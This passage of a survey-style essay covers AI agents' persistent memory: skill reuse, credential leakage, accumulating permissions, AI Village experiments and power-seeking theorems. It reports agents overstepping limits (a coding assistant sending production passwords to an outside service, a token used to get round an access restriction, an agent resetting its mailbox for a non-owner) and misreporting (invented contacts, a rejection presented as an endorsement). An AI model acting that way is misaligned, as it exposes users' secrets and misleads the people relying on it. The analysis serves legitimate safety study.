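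Terminal-Bench, at the far end, is a collection of command-line tasks with little in common. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes thirteen attempts to build up a memory across those tasks. A change was admitted only if it fixed the failure that prompted it and did not worsen results on a separate set of tasks, and none of the changes met both conditions.

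A saved skill therefore seems useful mainly for one kind of work. The office agent's deployment script would help with most goals that involve publishing something, which are common in an office, but it would not make the agent better at negotiating a contract. Abstract strategies apply to a wider range of tasks than saved routines do, but they help less with each task.

### Do they help a different model?

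Skills transfer much better to another model than to another task. The bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues had already suggested this, and several studies from 2026 support it.

*SkillCraft* (2026) had four models write skills for eight hard tasks, then let every model use the others' skills. All four had a 100% success rate with the skills Claude wrote. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) gave libraries built by Gemini 2.5 Flash, unaltered, to the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy rose by 10.7 to 32.8 points on five tasks. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 98.5% on simulated household chores using a library built with GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself scored 96.3%.

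Skills can lose some of their value when they move to a different model. In *SkillAdam* (2026), skills tuned with GPT-5.5 kept an average of 81.3% of their score when moved to GPT-5.4-mini, though part of that loss must be because the smaller model is weaker. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* suggests building skills from several models' transcripts as a remedy. Skills built this way reached 73.1% accuracy, while skills built from one model's transcripts reached between 36.0% and 59.4%.

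### How stored items lose value

A script works only while the systems it was written for stay the same. If the company moves its websites to a new host, the saved commands will fail and the agent will see an error message. A stale fact can do more damage because it produces no error. If the agent writes to a contact who has left the company, it may wait a week for an answer. Ding and colleagues describe how an old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the query better and nothing marks it as out of date. They also warn that an agent may reuse a procedure that succeeded once, even when it no longer fits the situation.

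Good measurements of this decay are hard to find. Chen and colleagues leave it to later work to study how stored fixes age as the software changes. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) comes closer by testing agents that analyse data from a changing environment over many periods. Qwen-3.5-397B did better with its history than without it. For Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model, the history helped early on but hurt in later periods. The paper attributes the difference to how well each model manages a long history, so stale content may not be the cause.

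As memory grows, retrieval gets harder because every new item competes with the others when the agent searches. In the hypothetical example from the office agent's deployments, retrieval found the script 80% of the time and the agent succeeded with probability 0.76. If a thousand new files cut retrieval to 40%, the probability of success would fall to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, even though the script itself had not changed.

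Li and colleagues report results consistent with this. Scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with up to three skills, and by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Skills with short or medium-length instructions brought gains of about 20 points, while those with the longest instructions, which only five tasks had, brought 0.7. But these comparisons are between different tasks, and harder tasks may have come with more skills and longer instructions.

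The right amount of memory also depends on the model. According to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), one weak model did best with about 29 selected guidelines, while a strong model with room to improve kept getting better as its memory grew. Gemma-4-31B got no overall benefit from any amount. The paper warns that too much memory on a weak model is hard to notice, because the agent does slightly worse without raising an error.

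### Would a stronger model need them?

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, makes the usual case for storing them: without a saved procedure, an agent has to spend tokens working it out again. That case gets weaker as the working out gets cheaper. Suppose the agent will need a procedure $k$ more times. Working it out afresh costs $d$ each time, finding and checking the saved copy costs $r$, and saving it in the first place costs $s$. The saved copy is then worth

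$$k\,(d - r) - s$$

In a hypothetical case, an agent needs 30 minutes to work out a deployment, 5 minutes to store a script for it and 2 minutes to read the script each time. If the agent will deploy ten more times, the script saves a net 275 minutes. If a better model can work out the deployment in 3 minutes, the same script saves only 5. The script would add nothing under the version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do, because the new model knows how to deploy without it.

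The map is different because a more capable model cannot work out its contents by reasoning alone. Finding out which systems feed the invoicing report might take two hours of looking through settings and waiting for replies, though a better model might ask better questions. If gathering the information continues to take as much time, the map keeps its value until the company changes its systems.

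Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the first half of this argument. They ran five models of different strength with the same memory. The three weakest, which fixed 31.3% of bugs or fewer unaided, gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points from the short document. The two strongest did worse with every form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Giving those two the correct precedent did not help, so retrieval was not the problem. Chen and colleagues think the record interfered with reasoning that would have found the bug anyway. These results come from one run per model, and the drop for Opus 4.8 amounts to eight bugs.

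Other studies provide weaker support. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, two models each built their own library for competition mathematics problems. The model that started at 44.2% gained 34.9 points, while the one that started at 69.8% gained only 11.6, partly because it had less room to improve. Li and colleagues found the smallest gains in mathematics and software engineering (9.7 and 11.6 points), where models have had the most training, and the largest in natural science (28.8 points).

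Their results for individual models, however, do not fit the argument well. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the gain from skills is about -0.03, which is essentially zero. GPT-5.5 had the best unaided scores and still gained 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in another. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, apparently because it could not use what it read. Leaving it out moves the correlation to -0.33, so among models good enough to follow a skill, stronger ones may have a mild tendency to gain less.

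Strong models can also benefit from memory on harder tasks. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, memory raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 73.3% to 83.1% on the most difficult group of tasks, which a weaker model could not solve with any amount of memory. If people give better models harder work, the effort needed to work out a procedure may not fall as quickly as assumed in the argument.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution* reports a gain that seems to have come mostly from tracking the current task rather than from stored skills, so it is not the evidence against the argument that it appears to be. The paper gave several models a memory package built from the mistakes of a mid-sized one, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9% on simulated retail customer service. The package also included a running list of what the agent still had to do in the current task. When the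 paper tested the parts separately on the mid-sized model, the list alone added 23.9 points and the skills alone added 2.0, with a margin of error that includes zero.

A stored procedure may be worth having even when the model could work it out, because the model can work it out differently each time. *SoK* argues that reliability is the main value of a skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) supports this with a breakdown of why skills help, in which keeping the agent to a dependable procedure accounts for 65.7% and supplying facts for only 4.5%.

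Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring the value of facts that an agent can get only by looking, so that last figure is weak evidence that facts are unimportant. Li and colleagues' reviewers, for instance, rejected any skill that mentioned task-specific file names, paths or numbers, since these would give away the answer. One such skill got through by accident in the trial of self-written skills. The task was to fix a web page whose contents jumped around as it loaded. The skill came from a session in which the agent had explored the same page, and it listed the faulty components by name and the order in which to fix them. Claude Code passed every time with this skill and never with the supplied one, which gave general advice. Li and colleagues reasonably treat this as a leak, but an office agent returns to the same systems every week, and its map would contain notes of this kind.

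## Stored credentials, permissions and contacts

An agent's access tokens, accounts, saved approvals and reputation with colleagues depend on other people, who can withdraw them. If the agent lost its map of the company's systems, it could rebuild the map by exploring them, but if it lost an access token, someone at the company would have to issue a new one.

Better reasoning doesn't help an agent guess a key. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an agent that tried a trillion every second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. A stronger model might be better at finding a flaw in the server or talking an administrator into issuing a new token. But it would have to do one of those things first, while a session that finds a valid token in its memory store can start work at once.

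### How a credential works

A credential is a password, key, token or login session that a system accepts as proof of a right to act. Its value to an agent depends on who holds it, what it allows, how long it lasts and whether someone can cancel it.

Many systems check only a credential's string of characters, so anyone who copies it can use it, not just the person or program it was meant for. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' credentials to hardware, notes that other programs on the same machine can often read such secrets. It adds that services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for.

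A credential's scope is what it allows, such as reading one log or publishing to every website, and it can widen after an agent has saved the credential. For over a decade, Google told developers that its API keys (strings that identify a program to a service) were not secret. Its Gemini service then began accepting the same keys for access to private data. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the security company Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 such keys on public websites. An agent with one of them in its memory store would have gained this access without doing anything.

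Stored credentials can last from minutes to years. OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without the password, often uses tokens that expire quickly. It may also supply a second token for getting new ones, so an agent that stores both can keep its access long after the first token expires. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

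When an issuer revokes a credential, every copy of it stops working. Deleting one copy leaves the others usable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that secrets developers had removed from 107 code repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies. Issuers can also be slow to revoke. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked*, a blog post relaying figures from the security vendor GitGuardian, reports that 64% of leaked secrets found in 2022 still worked in 2025. Some credentials have no issuer to revoke them. If someone copies the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner can only move the money elsewhere.

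### How credentials get into memory

Sometimes a user pastes a key into the conversation. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists the places where copies may end up, including the saved conversation, the record of the agent's actions and its messages to other agents. The user may have meant the key for one task, but these systems are built to store text and retrieve it later.

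An agent can also read a credential from a configuration file. Many harnesses run skills directly on the user's computer, where a skill can open any file the user can. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this "ambient authority", meaning that a program inherits all the rights of its environment without anyone approving each credential. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, describe a skill for processing e-books that ran code written by a language model. That code had access to the user's login keys for other machines and to secrets that other skills had stored in a shared folder.

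Tool output is a third source. A developer might have a script print a key to check that it loaded correctly. In ordinary software, the key would appear on a screen or in a log file, but an agent's harness puts printed output into the model's context. From there, the key can be copied into a saved transcript or a note.

Finally, the agent may keep the credential when it summarises its work. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents that had learned secrets, such as the user's occupation, during their tasks. The agents wrote the secret to memory in 93.3% of sessions when the task required the secret, and in 25.5% when it did not. These percentages may not hold for passwords. But if agents tend to save what a task required, they are likely to save credentials, because any task that involves logging in requires one.

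Users may not know that an agent has stored a copy of a key, and if they don't, they are unlikely to revoke the key because of it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes memories that users ask an agent to save from those it saves automatically, and stores that users can inspect from those that may stay hidden. Deletion can also be incomplete. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), databases that search by similarity often only mark an entry as deleted, and removing it permanently takes a further, resource-intensive step.

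### How often agents expose secrets

The best measurements are of published skills, not the memory stores of working agents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs of credentials, ran the suspicious skills in isolated environments with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results. They found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 leaked credentials through carelessness. Printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities.

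Li, Guo and colleagues found far fewer leaks when they examined all 48,682 skills in a different registry. Their software flagged 2,511 skills that might print a secret, 433 of which had some sign of a credential near the print command. They checked those 433 by hand and confirmed 22 leaks. The rest mostly printed harmless things, such as a file path or the name of a key. Six of 100 skills sampled from the other flagged skills also leaked, which suggests about 125 more leaks, for a total of roughly 0.3% of the registry.

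Li, Guo and colleagues put the earlier study's count of leaks through printed output at 352, or 2.1% of its sample. Part of the sevenfold difference may come from the registries, and the methods also differed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the skills, which can reveal secrets that appear only at run time, while Li, Guo and colleagues searched for leaks by reading code. Neither rate measures how many agents have a working key in memory, since a published skill may never run and what it prints may never reach a later session.

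Configuration files provide more direct evidence of storage. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which (about 9%) were valid. The survey covered only published files, so it is weak evidence about private ones. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how the settings folders of coding assistants accumulate secrets that developers then upload with the rest of a project.

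The evidence on agent memory itself is mostly anecdotal. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer, head of the agent-memory company Vectorize, said he was surprised by how much sensitive information his own coding agents had saved. He described API keys and other credentials stored in plain text, but gave no count.

### Ten sessions over three weeks

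An incident reported in November 2026 shows that an agent can expose the same passwords repeatedly without remembering them. The account in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* comes from NordLayer, a security vendor that found the case with its own monitoring product. The report does not name the company involved.

An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed a GitLab access token to reach the code, and the project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file that held one. The same file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to the outside AI service that ran the model. Once, when it was working in a fresh copy of the project without the file, it printed all the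 computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) and exposed more credentials.

The assistant eventually reported that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them. NordLayer's expert, Vakaris Noreika, blamed a limitation of current technology, saying that agents do not retain rules between sessions and sometimes break them even within one.

The first part of that is too sweeping, since the bank agents tested by Tablan and colleagues did carry rules from one conversation to the next. But forgetting earlier warnings seems to have contributed to the exposure here. The project's instructions persisted across sessions and repeatedly directed the assistant to the file, but apparently no lasting instruction told it to read only the line it needed. A saved warning might have prevented the exposure, but clearing the assistant's memory would not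 have, because it could find the passwords again each time.

### Remembering a key and having the right to use it

A credential can keep working after the permission to use it has ended. Suppose an administrator gives the office agent a token to publish one page. The agent publishes the page and saves the token, which works for another year. The server would accept the token for a second page even though nobody has approved one.

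Zhu and Cai use the term "authority persistence" for keeping credentials or permission to act after the original interaction ends. The clearest case is a standing permission, an approval that stays in force after the task it was given for. The table shows how stored access can differ from legitimate authority.

| The office agent's situation | Token in memory | Server accepts it | Use is authorised |
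|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the approved page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a one-time approval has ended | Yes | Yes | No |
| After the administrator revokes both token and approval | Yes | No | No |
| Standing approval, but the token has expired | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is the dangerous one, because nothing fails when the agent goes ahead. TechRadar's report describes a similar real case. A company's MCP connection appeared to stop an assistant from reading pages in Confluence, the company's documentation system. An employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and it did. The employee may only have wanted convenience, but the fact that the token worked didn't mean the company had agreed to give the assistant access.

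Saved approvals can also work without the model reading them. If a user tells a harness to always allow a certain command, the harness may store that choice in its configuration and stop prompting for approval. By contrast, a note in the agent's memory only describes an approval. If a note reads "approved to publish" but omits "this page only", the agent could easily take it as a general permission in a later session.

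According to Zhu and Cai, lasting permissions create a different kind of risk from lasting memories. An agent with lasting permission to change live systems may keep changing them after the company's policy has changed, or affect people whom nobody considered when granting the permission. Plain-language instructions make this worse because they leave so much out. "Handle my travel", for example, includes no spending limit or rule about who may see a passport. Zhu and Cai argue for this risk without measuring it, and they found much better public evidence on agents finishing limited tasks than on agents managing obligations over weeks or months.

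### What permissions add up to

An agent that keeps all its permissions can connect many systems, even if each permission looks modest on its own. Suppose the office agent has five tasks, each task needs two systems that no other task uses, and the agent can read from and write to all of them. One task copies figures from the sales database to a report, for example, and another takes names from the staff directory for a mailing list.

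If a separate agent does each of the five tasks and shares nothing with the others, data can move in either direction between the two systems each task uses, which makes 5 × 2 = 10 directed routes. If one agent keeps all ten permissions, it can move data from any of the ten systems to any of the other nine, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 routes. The company has approved the same ten permissions in both cases, but 80 of the 90 routes serve none of the five tasks.

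Each new permission also adds more routes than the one before. The second adds two and the tenth adds 18, because the tenth connects a new system to nine others in both directions. An administrator who considers only the current request will see one more system and may well miss the routes it adds.

Restricting permissions reduces the number of routes for both setups. If one system in each pair is read-only, the separate agents have five routes and the combined agent has 5 × 9 = 45, which is still nine times as many.

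Ending each permission with its task helps less if the agent's memory survives. Suppose the agent does the five tasks in order and never has access to more than two systems at once. It still has the ten routes within tasks, and it can also save something from an earlier task and write it to a system in a later one. There are ten ways to pair an earlier task with a later one, and each pair has 2 × 2 = 4 such routes. That adds 40 routes, for a total of 50, compared with 90 when the permissions last. To get back to ten, the company would also have to stop data from passing between tasks through memory.

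These numbers count possible routes but don't measure how likely or how harmful each one is. A route from the payroll system to a public website matters more than one between two test servers. Still, the incident with the coding assistant shows how easily the number can grow by accident. The assistant needed only one system, which gives no routes between systems. Its configuration file had credentials for at least four, which gives at least 4 × 3 = 12 possible routes if they all allowed reading and writing. TechRadar doesn't report that the assistant used any of them.

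### Contacts and standing

The office agent can save a colleague's address, but the colleague's willingness to reply depends on their opinion of the agent, which may change while the memory store stays the same. The agent's reputation exists almost entirely outside the store, in other people's opinions and in the records of the services the agent uses.

There is very little evidence on how agents build up contacts or reputation. Most of it comes from two projects that gave agents email and other accounts for weeks or months. Neither measured whether a contact made in one task helped with a later one.

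In the shorter project, run in February 2026 and reported in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents persistent memory, email and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them fail. The paper presents eleven case studies and does not estimate how often such failures occur. The agents also ran without some recommended security measures.

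The agents were not very good at acquiring or using contacts by themselves. They needed a lot of human help to set up their email accounts. When the researchers gave them only the names of lab members and told them to send greetings, some failed to find the right addresses and needed correcting. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered. The software could start sessions on a schedule, but the agents rarely used this to pursue anything without instructions.

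In one case, a researcher who was not an agent's owner asked the agent to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher kept pressing and twice approved a more drastic step, the agent reset its email setup and lost access to its own mailbox, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agent gave up its owner's resource to please someone with no authority over it, so its failure to distinguish the owner's authority from the researcher's mattered more than anything in its memory.

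The longer project, AI Village, has run since April 2025. It gives agents their own computers, a shared chat and a series of open-ended goals, and their memories carry over from one goal to the next. Each agent also gets a Google account and a GitHub account, and the agents share a token for publishing websites. Some have used their Google accounts to join Substack, a newsletter service, and Twitter. An agent that remembers its accounts can thus use them to get others. But according to the project's description, an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never posts again.

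Some of the contacts in the agents' notes and messages were made up. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 people while organising an event. The other agents believed it and wasted more than eight hours. In a later campaign, agents using Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

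An agent's reputation can differ from what its memory records. The agents had built a website for checking eligibility for benefits and were asking charities to use it. Only Heifer International answered, and AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that both of its replies were explicit rejections. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the agents treated a polite rejection as "social proof" and saved it to memory for use in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used their website to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, though the endorsement stored in their memory had not improved their standing with Heifer.

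The project also had successes, such as Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter, which gained 98 subscribers in a week and had 106 when Tekofsky wrote about it. Tekofsky calls the project's results "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen, not how often. Each model usually had only one running copy with one memory, and newer models did much better than those from early 2025. So both the successes and the failures are poor guides to what a current office agent would do.

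An agent's standing with websites can matter as much as its standing with people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a message apparently written by an agent that was trying to earn money online. The agent reported that over twenty hours it was obstructed by websites that treated its IP address as suspicious and by puzzles meant to keep out bots, but never by an identity check. This is one unverified account, but an established login would probably have spared the agent some of those obstacles.

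People can also take offence at being contacted. In December 2025, AI Village agents with the goal of performing acts of kindness sent unsolicited thank-you emails. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that one went to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. The agent had an email account and a working address for Pike, but these didn't make its message welcome.

AI Village now requires its agents to get approval before contacting real people. Each request must describe who would receive the message and what it would contain. The agents kept their email accounts and don't need approval to answer someone who wrote to them first, so an agent gains a small permission whenever a new person emails it.

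## Why stores grow, and whether growth shows power-seeking

Much of an agent's memory store can grow without the agent trying to enlarge it, as AI Village's contact permissions do. The office agent might have saved its deployment script for any of four reasons, and only one of them requires the agent to have a goal that the script would serve.

### Four ways a script gets saved

An agent's memory store may grow because a designer told the agent to save what it learns. In many memory systems, the harness prompts the model to do this. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a substantial portion of the systems in the literature involve no reinforcement learning, and in several of them the model writes entries on request without any training in what to keep. The growth of such a store reflects the designer's goals and is little evidence of the agent's, except that the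 agent follows instructions.

A retention rule can also leave a store with mostly useful items, even if the agent saves things at random. Suppose the office agent saves 100 notes, 20 of which would help with later work, and the harness deletes any note that no session opens within a month. If sessions open 90% of the helpful notes and 10% of the others, 18 helpful notes and 8 others survive, which raises the helpful share from 20% to 69%. Someone who saw only the surviving notes might conclude that the agent had chosen them with its future needs in mind.

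Developers can also train a model to save things that will help with later tasks. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward, and developers can give the reward when something the model saved turns out to help later. The resulting agent saves useful things because doing so was rewarded in training, whether or not it is planning for a later task.

Finally, the agent may save the script because it has worked out that the script would help it reach some goal. Of the four causes, only this one is the seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. The goal could be harmless, such as finishing next week's assignments sooner.

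### What trained memory systems learn to keep

The effects of training are easy to mistake for planning. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to manage notes on long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model chooses whether to add a note, update one, delete one or do nothing. Another model, which stays fixed during this training, then uses the notes to answer a question. The note-keeping model receives a reward only if the answer exactly matches the correct one.

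This reward taught the model to combine related facts. In one conversation, a man mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained model treated this as a contradiction and deleted its notes about Buddy, while the trained model updated its note to include both dogs. After training on only 152 questions, the system scored 62.7 from a judging model, compared with 45.7 for an existing memory system built on the same language model. But Yan and colleagues also trained the model that answers the questions, so better note-keeping accounts for only part of the gain.

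A reward for correct answers does nothing to discourage a large store. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, warn that storing everything becomes attractive if only recall counts. They therefore scored each stretch of about ten conversational turns with a formula that amounts to

$$\text{score} = \text{recall} + 2 \times \text{evidence} - 0.3 \times \text{growth}$$

Recall measures how well the store supports answers to questions about that stretch. Some of these questions are deliberately about things that should not be in the store, such as a chatbot's encouraging remark, and the right answer is that no record exists. Evidence measures how much of what the stretch contributed appears in answers to questions that span several stretches. Growth is a penalty between 0 and 1 that depends on how much longer the store has become relative to the new text.

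Both safeguards look fairly mild. The growth penalty can subtract at most 0.3 points, so saving something that raises the evidence score by more than 0.15 increases the total reward however much text it adds. Ordinary questions outnumber traps by about 19 to 1. Fei and colleagues did not test what the model would store without the traps or the penalty. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) rewards brevity more directly. Part of its reward is the fraction by which the store is shorter than the input, so a model that copied everything would score 0 on this part, and one that kept a tenth would score 0.9.

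The questions also influence which details the model keeps. Fei and colleagues check that it keeps exact names, numbers, software versions and file paths. Their examples of what to leave out are greetings, vague praise and generic remarks, and none of their eight question types concerns passwords. A model trained this way could well save an access token as another exact detail.

The training raised the model's average score across four memory systems from 47.7% to 55.5%, about the same as Claude Opus 5 (54.6%). On the one system not used in training, the score rose from 51.0% to 56.9%. These figures come from a fifth of each benchmark, but they suggest that a learned way of saving can carry over to an unfamiliar harness. Deleting the store would not remove what the model learned, because that is in its weights.

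In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to save code instead of facts. The agent worked on pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and could save functions from the first task to use in the second. Each task earned up to one point for success. If the agent completed the second task using a function from the first, the second task earned an extra point, and so did the first if the agent had completed it too. Saving a useful function therefore doubled the most the agent could earn for the first task.

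With this bonus, the agent completed all three tasks in 60.7% of AppWorld's scenarios. An agent trained with the ordinary reward alone did so in 55.4%, so rewarding later use made a difference. When Wang and colleagues emptied the trained agent's library, its score fell to 54.8%. Before training, the model saved more functions than the fully trained agent but later used fewer of them. In this case, the agent with the larger store was worse at preparing for later tasks.

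The rewards in these experiments cover fairly short periods. Yan and colleagues reward answers about a single long conversation, and Wang and colleagues look one task ahead. Fei and colleagues assign credit within a window of at most five stretches, so a bad note is not penalized for trouble it causes after the window closes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains models to use ordinary files as memory within a single episode. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the field as gradually extending the period over which rewards shape memory.

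Even a short-term reward can produce behavior that looks like power-seeking. Someone watching Wang and colleagues' agent would see it write a reusable function when direct commands might have been enough, and save the function for a task it had not yet received. The agent could be doing this out of habit, or because it considers what it will need later. Both would have earned the same reward in training, so an observer cannot tell from the reward alone which one the agent learned.

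### What the theorems prove

The formal case for expecting agents to plan this way comes from two theorems by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies, the best ways of acting for a given goal. In the first theorem, if an agent's possible futures from one state include a relabeled copy of those from another, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most goals. The second theorem covers two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal for most goals.

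"Most" here refers to a count of how many ways of rearranging a goal's rewards among states favor each side. Suppose one action can lead to any of three permanent end states and another leads to only one, and the goal values the four end states at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign those values, 18 put the best end state within reach of the first action and 6 put it within reach of the second.

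The theorem fits some decisions about memory better than others. Permanently erasing the only copy of a store closes off futures, so an optimal agent would tend to keep it. But if the office agent declines a token, it can usually ask for it again tomorrow. The two choices then don't lead into separate parts of the environment, so the theorem doesn't show that taking the token today is usually best. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents with a long view would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

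Real agents are not optimal, but Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a version of the results for slightly suboptimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) requires only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. In one example, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. For most settings, retargetable decision-makers end up in the larger set of outcomes, even if they do not maximise anything.

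A decision-maker that chooses A for every value of the parameter is not retargetable. If an office agent's harness writes a summary after every session, the agent would save the same amount whatever its goal, so its saving is not retargetable either. The theorem therefore does not explain why its store grows.

### The objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the theorems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges, and the later *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sets out three. Thorstad does not dispute that money or power would help with many goals, but he challenges the claim that agents will therefore pursue them, especially to the point of catastrophe.

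One of his challenges is that people draw the wrong conclusion from the theorems, which bear on whether an agent would avoid being shut down. The further claim that it would gather resources rests on the conjecture. "Power" in Turner and colleagues' sense also just means a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which an agent could seek in order to benefit humanity or to drink green tea.

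Another challenge is about counting outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal, so designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting states is a bad way to predict what agents will do.

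The Dreamland case does bear on the claim that a store is useful, at least if usefulness is measured by counting the ends a store serves. The result then depends on which ends count as separate, as it does with the four websites in the POWER example.

Thorstad also objects that rearranged goals have no influence on an actual agent. An agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would favor staying on. In his example, swapping the values he places on helping an old woman across the street and on robbing her would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. In a forum discussion, Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems alone establish only what happens when one selects from a whole range of agents. He adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna gives more direct support for expecting particular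 trained agents to seek power.

This last objection is much weaker against claims about usefulness than against claims about power-seeking. Whoever gives the office agent its next task will set its next goal, so a spread of goals describes the requests people might actually make. Averaging over those requests is a sensible way to value a token.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what decision theory would imply about an agent whose basic desires were chosen at random. He finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's desires as they are. The first would give the office agent a reason to keep its map, since looking up a server's address is more reliable than guessing it. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options but argues that disempowering humans might not preserve them, because it could leave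 fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, an agent that tricks a colleague into giving it a password gains a credential but may lose someone who answers its questions.

So Gallow's argument implies a limit on how far agents would go to get resources, but it doesn't dispute that resources are useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point. They note that a state can seek power without wanting to destroy its competitors, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

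A store can turn a weak bias toward saving into a lasting gain, but the gain may be small. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to save an item, and a slight bias raises its probability of saving from 50% to 55%. It would end up with about 550 items instead of 500, which is 10% more but far fewer than the 1,000 it would have if it saved at every chance.

Southan, Ward and Semler make a narrower objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Bostrom includes preserving one's goals in his list of useful means because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it continues to have. They reply that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They conclude that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

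In the LessWrong comments on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader replied that people will probably build AI systems with self-protecting preferences. Such a system would judge all future outcomes by its present values, so it would rate a future in which it had other values as worse. The reader expects this because humans are roughly like that, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not, and current systems seem to be a bit like that. In the same discussion, Southan allowed that an agent might have a reason to avoid changing its goals in ways that lead to an outcome it believes is wrong. But he pointed out that instrumental convergence doesn't assume any moral truths, so its defenders can't rely on them.

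The timing problem matters for seeking over a long period, because an agent that drops its goal also loses its reason to gather things for it, although whatever it has already saved stays in the store. The problem doesn't change how useful a token is, or directly challenge the idea that an agent with a goal would seek one.

### Can an agent that forgets seek anything?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt about whether language-model agents stay coherent enough over time to have lasting aims. They point out that the underlying models keep no record from one call to the next, can give different outputs for the same input, can behave very differently after small changes in wording, and have contact with the world only through text. In their view, these features undermine an agent's continuity within a run and its persistence between runs.

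Perrier and Bennett do not think a memory store solves this problem. The store is added to the model's context, but the model's output may still contradict it. Two agents can share a model and have partly overlapping stores, or one agent can switch between several stores, and it is then unclear which agent has persisted. If the office agent's store steadily gains credentials over six months, Perrier and Bennett would presumably question whether any single agent had been accumulating them.

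One reply, suggested by Fei and colleagues' description of memory, is that the store carries the consequences of one decision into the next, even if every call to the model starts with a fresh prompt. Perrier and Bennett themselves say that a corporation persists through stable legal practices, even though it has no body. A harness that loads the same notes at the start of every session might give an agent some of that stability.

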